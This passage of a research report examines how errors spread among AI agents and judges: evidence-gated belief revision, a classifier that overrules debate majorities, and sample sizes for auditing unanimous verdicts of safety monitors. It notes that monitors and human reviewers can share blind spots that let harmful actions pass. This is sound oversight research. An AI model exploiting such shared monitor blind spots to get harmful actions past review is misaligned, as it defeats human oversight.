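A designer who controls the exchange can restrict what may change an estimate. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, proposes that a program hold each agent's official estimate and apply rules fixed in advance. The program accepts a revision only if it comes with validated evidence, such as a tool's output or a passage from an approved source. Otherwise it keeps the agent's leading answer and may lower the agent's confidence in it. Under these rules, persuasion, repetition and the size of a majority can't change an answer or make an agent more certain.

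These rules prevent new errors from spreading when agents communicate, but don't correct existing ones. In one simulation, 20 agents received no evidence and averaged one another's estimates, then exaggerated the result. When all the agents could see one another's estimates, 49% of the runs ended with every agent at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. This never happened with the rules in force, because each agent kept its first answer, which was wrong about half the time.

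In another simulation, Alqithami tests what happens when the evidence is faulty. There are 25 agents, most of which initially favour the wrong answer, and five pieces of evidence from different issuers. Each piece supports the right answer unless its label is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. The label errors are either independent or fully correlated, in which case all five labels are right or all five are wrong. Each update starts again from the agent's first estimate, so receiving the same piece twice has no effect. The table gives average accuracy over 400 runs.

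| An agent revises its estimate | Independent label errors | Fully correlated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| On any evidence | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| If at least three items support one answer | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| If all five items support one answer | 51.1% | 84.0% |

Requiring unanimity does the most harm when errors are independent. Five independent labels all agree only 33% of the time, so this rule usually leaves the agents with their poor first answers. Fully correlated labels always agree, even when they are all wrong, so requiring unanimity gives no protection against shared errors.

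The shared errors also make the agents overconfident. The update multiplies the odds by 4 for each item, which is correct for a single label with a 20% error rate. Five matching items therefore multiply the odds by 1,024. If their errors are fully correlated, the five items provide no more evidence than one, so the factor should be 4. An agent that starts at 40% would move to 99.9% when the evidence justifies only 73%.

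Alqithami also tested the rules on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 scientific claims. Working alone, the model was right 49.0% of the time. Showing it relevant passages raised this to 61.5%, but adding persuasive messages without checkable sources lowered it to 33.5%. The rules required a second model to find support for the new answer in a passage that the first had cited, and with them accuracy was 53.0%. They undid much of the damage from persuasion, although the gain over the model's first answers was not statistically clear. Of the 51 revisions that the program accepted, 20 led to a wrong answer. The program can check where a passage came from, but not whether the second model has read it correctly, and several authentic sources can repeat the same mistake.

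### When to overrule a majority

Another option is to have the models debate, then use the record of the debate to decide whether to trust the majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 benchmark questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them.

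He and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those cases. The classifier, a set of small decision trees rather than a language model, uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe behaviour, such as who changed position, how often the models endorsed one another's reasoning and whether the dissenter offered new arguments. Eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning on each side. The classifier reversed 48 majority verdicts, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points from 74.3%. All 11 reversals on mathematics questions were correct.

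When GPT-4o read the debates and decided for itself, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, because it sided with 70 correct dissenters but wrongly reversed 94 verdicts. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. The classifier was also much more cautious, because they tuned it to reverse a verdict only when the expected gain was clear. They tuned this threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. A single threshold for all the benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points.

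The classifier must be trained on labelled debates, and it can act only when someone dissents. The majority was wrong on about 450 questions, and on about 275 of these no lone dissenter had the right answer. This limit would be tighter for copies of one model. In Batra and colleagues' debates among copies of Qwen, about nine in ten of the majority's errors were unanimous, so even a perfect classifier could have gained only about one point.

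### What labels can establish

Unanimous errors can't be detected from the votes alone, so someone has to check verdicts that no judge disputed. A small random sample can be enough to find one. The unanimous verdicts of Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, so checking 50 of them at random would find at least one error more than 99% of the time. That would be enough to discredit the assumption of independence, but not to measure the error rate well, since the standard error would be about four percentage points.

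An audit needs more checks when harm is rare. If 8% of actions in the blind-spot example are harmful instead of half, the true chance of harm when all three monitors say "safe" is 1.1%, while multiplication gives 0.08%. Fifty checks would then have only a 44% chance of finding a harmful action, and a 95% chance would take about 260. As a rule of thumb, if an audit finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of checks. An operator who wants to show that fewer than 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong therefore needs to check about 300 and find no errors.

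With more labels, a designer can avoid modelling the dependence. Three monitors that flag or pass can produce eight patterns of votes. For a new log, the right estimate is the share of past logs with the same pattern that were harmful, however the errors are related. But nine monitors can produce 512 patterns, most too rare to measure, so for large panels the designer has to model the dependence and use the labels to check the model. If the aim is only to choose one good monitor, Berti-Equille's result suggests that 20 labels may be enough when the candidates differ widely.

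A standard method for supplementing a few labels with many verdicts from an AI judge takes the judge's average verdict over a large unlabelled set and corrects it by the average gap between verdicts and labels on a small labelled set. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can more than halve the number of labels needed to measure the model's accuracy.

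A simple case shows why, and how shared errors make it worse. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then with unlimited unlabelled items, n labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model right whenever their answers match. The table shows what 100 labels are then worth.

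| Share of the model's errors that the judge also makes | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| 10%, as independence would produce | 164 |
| 50% | 125 |
| All | 100 |

A judge that makes all the same mistakes as the model it evaluates marks every answer as correct, so its verdicts contribute nothing. The same arithmetic applies to a panel's combined verdict. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theoretical limit allows. The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates, but such a judge is hardest to find for the most capable agents.

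An audit of labelled cases covers only the kinds of action in its sample, so it can miss an error that all the monitors make on a new kind of attack. It also can't detect a mistake that the reviewers who supply the labels share with the monitors. If a harmful log looks harmless to both groups for the same reason, the audit will count the monitors' verdict as correct.
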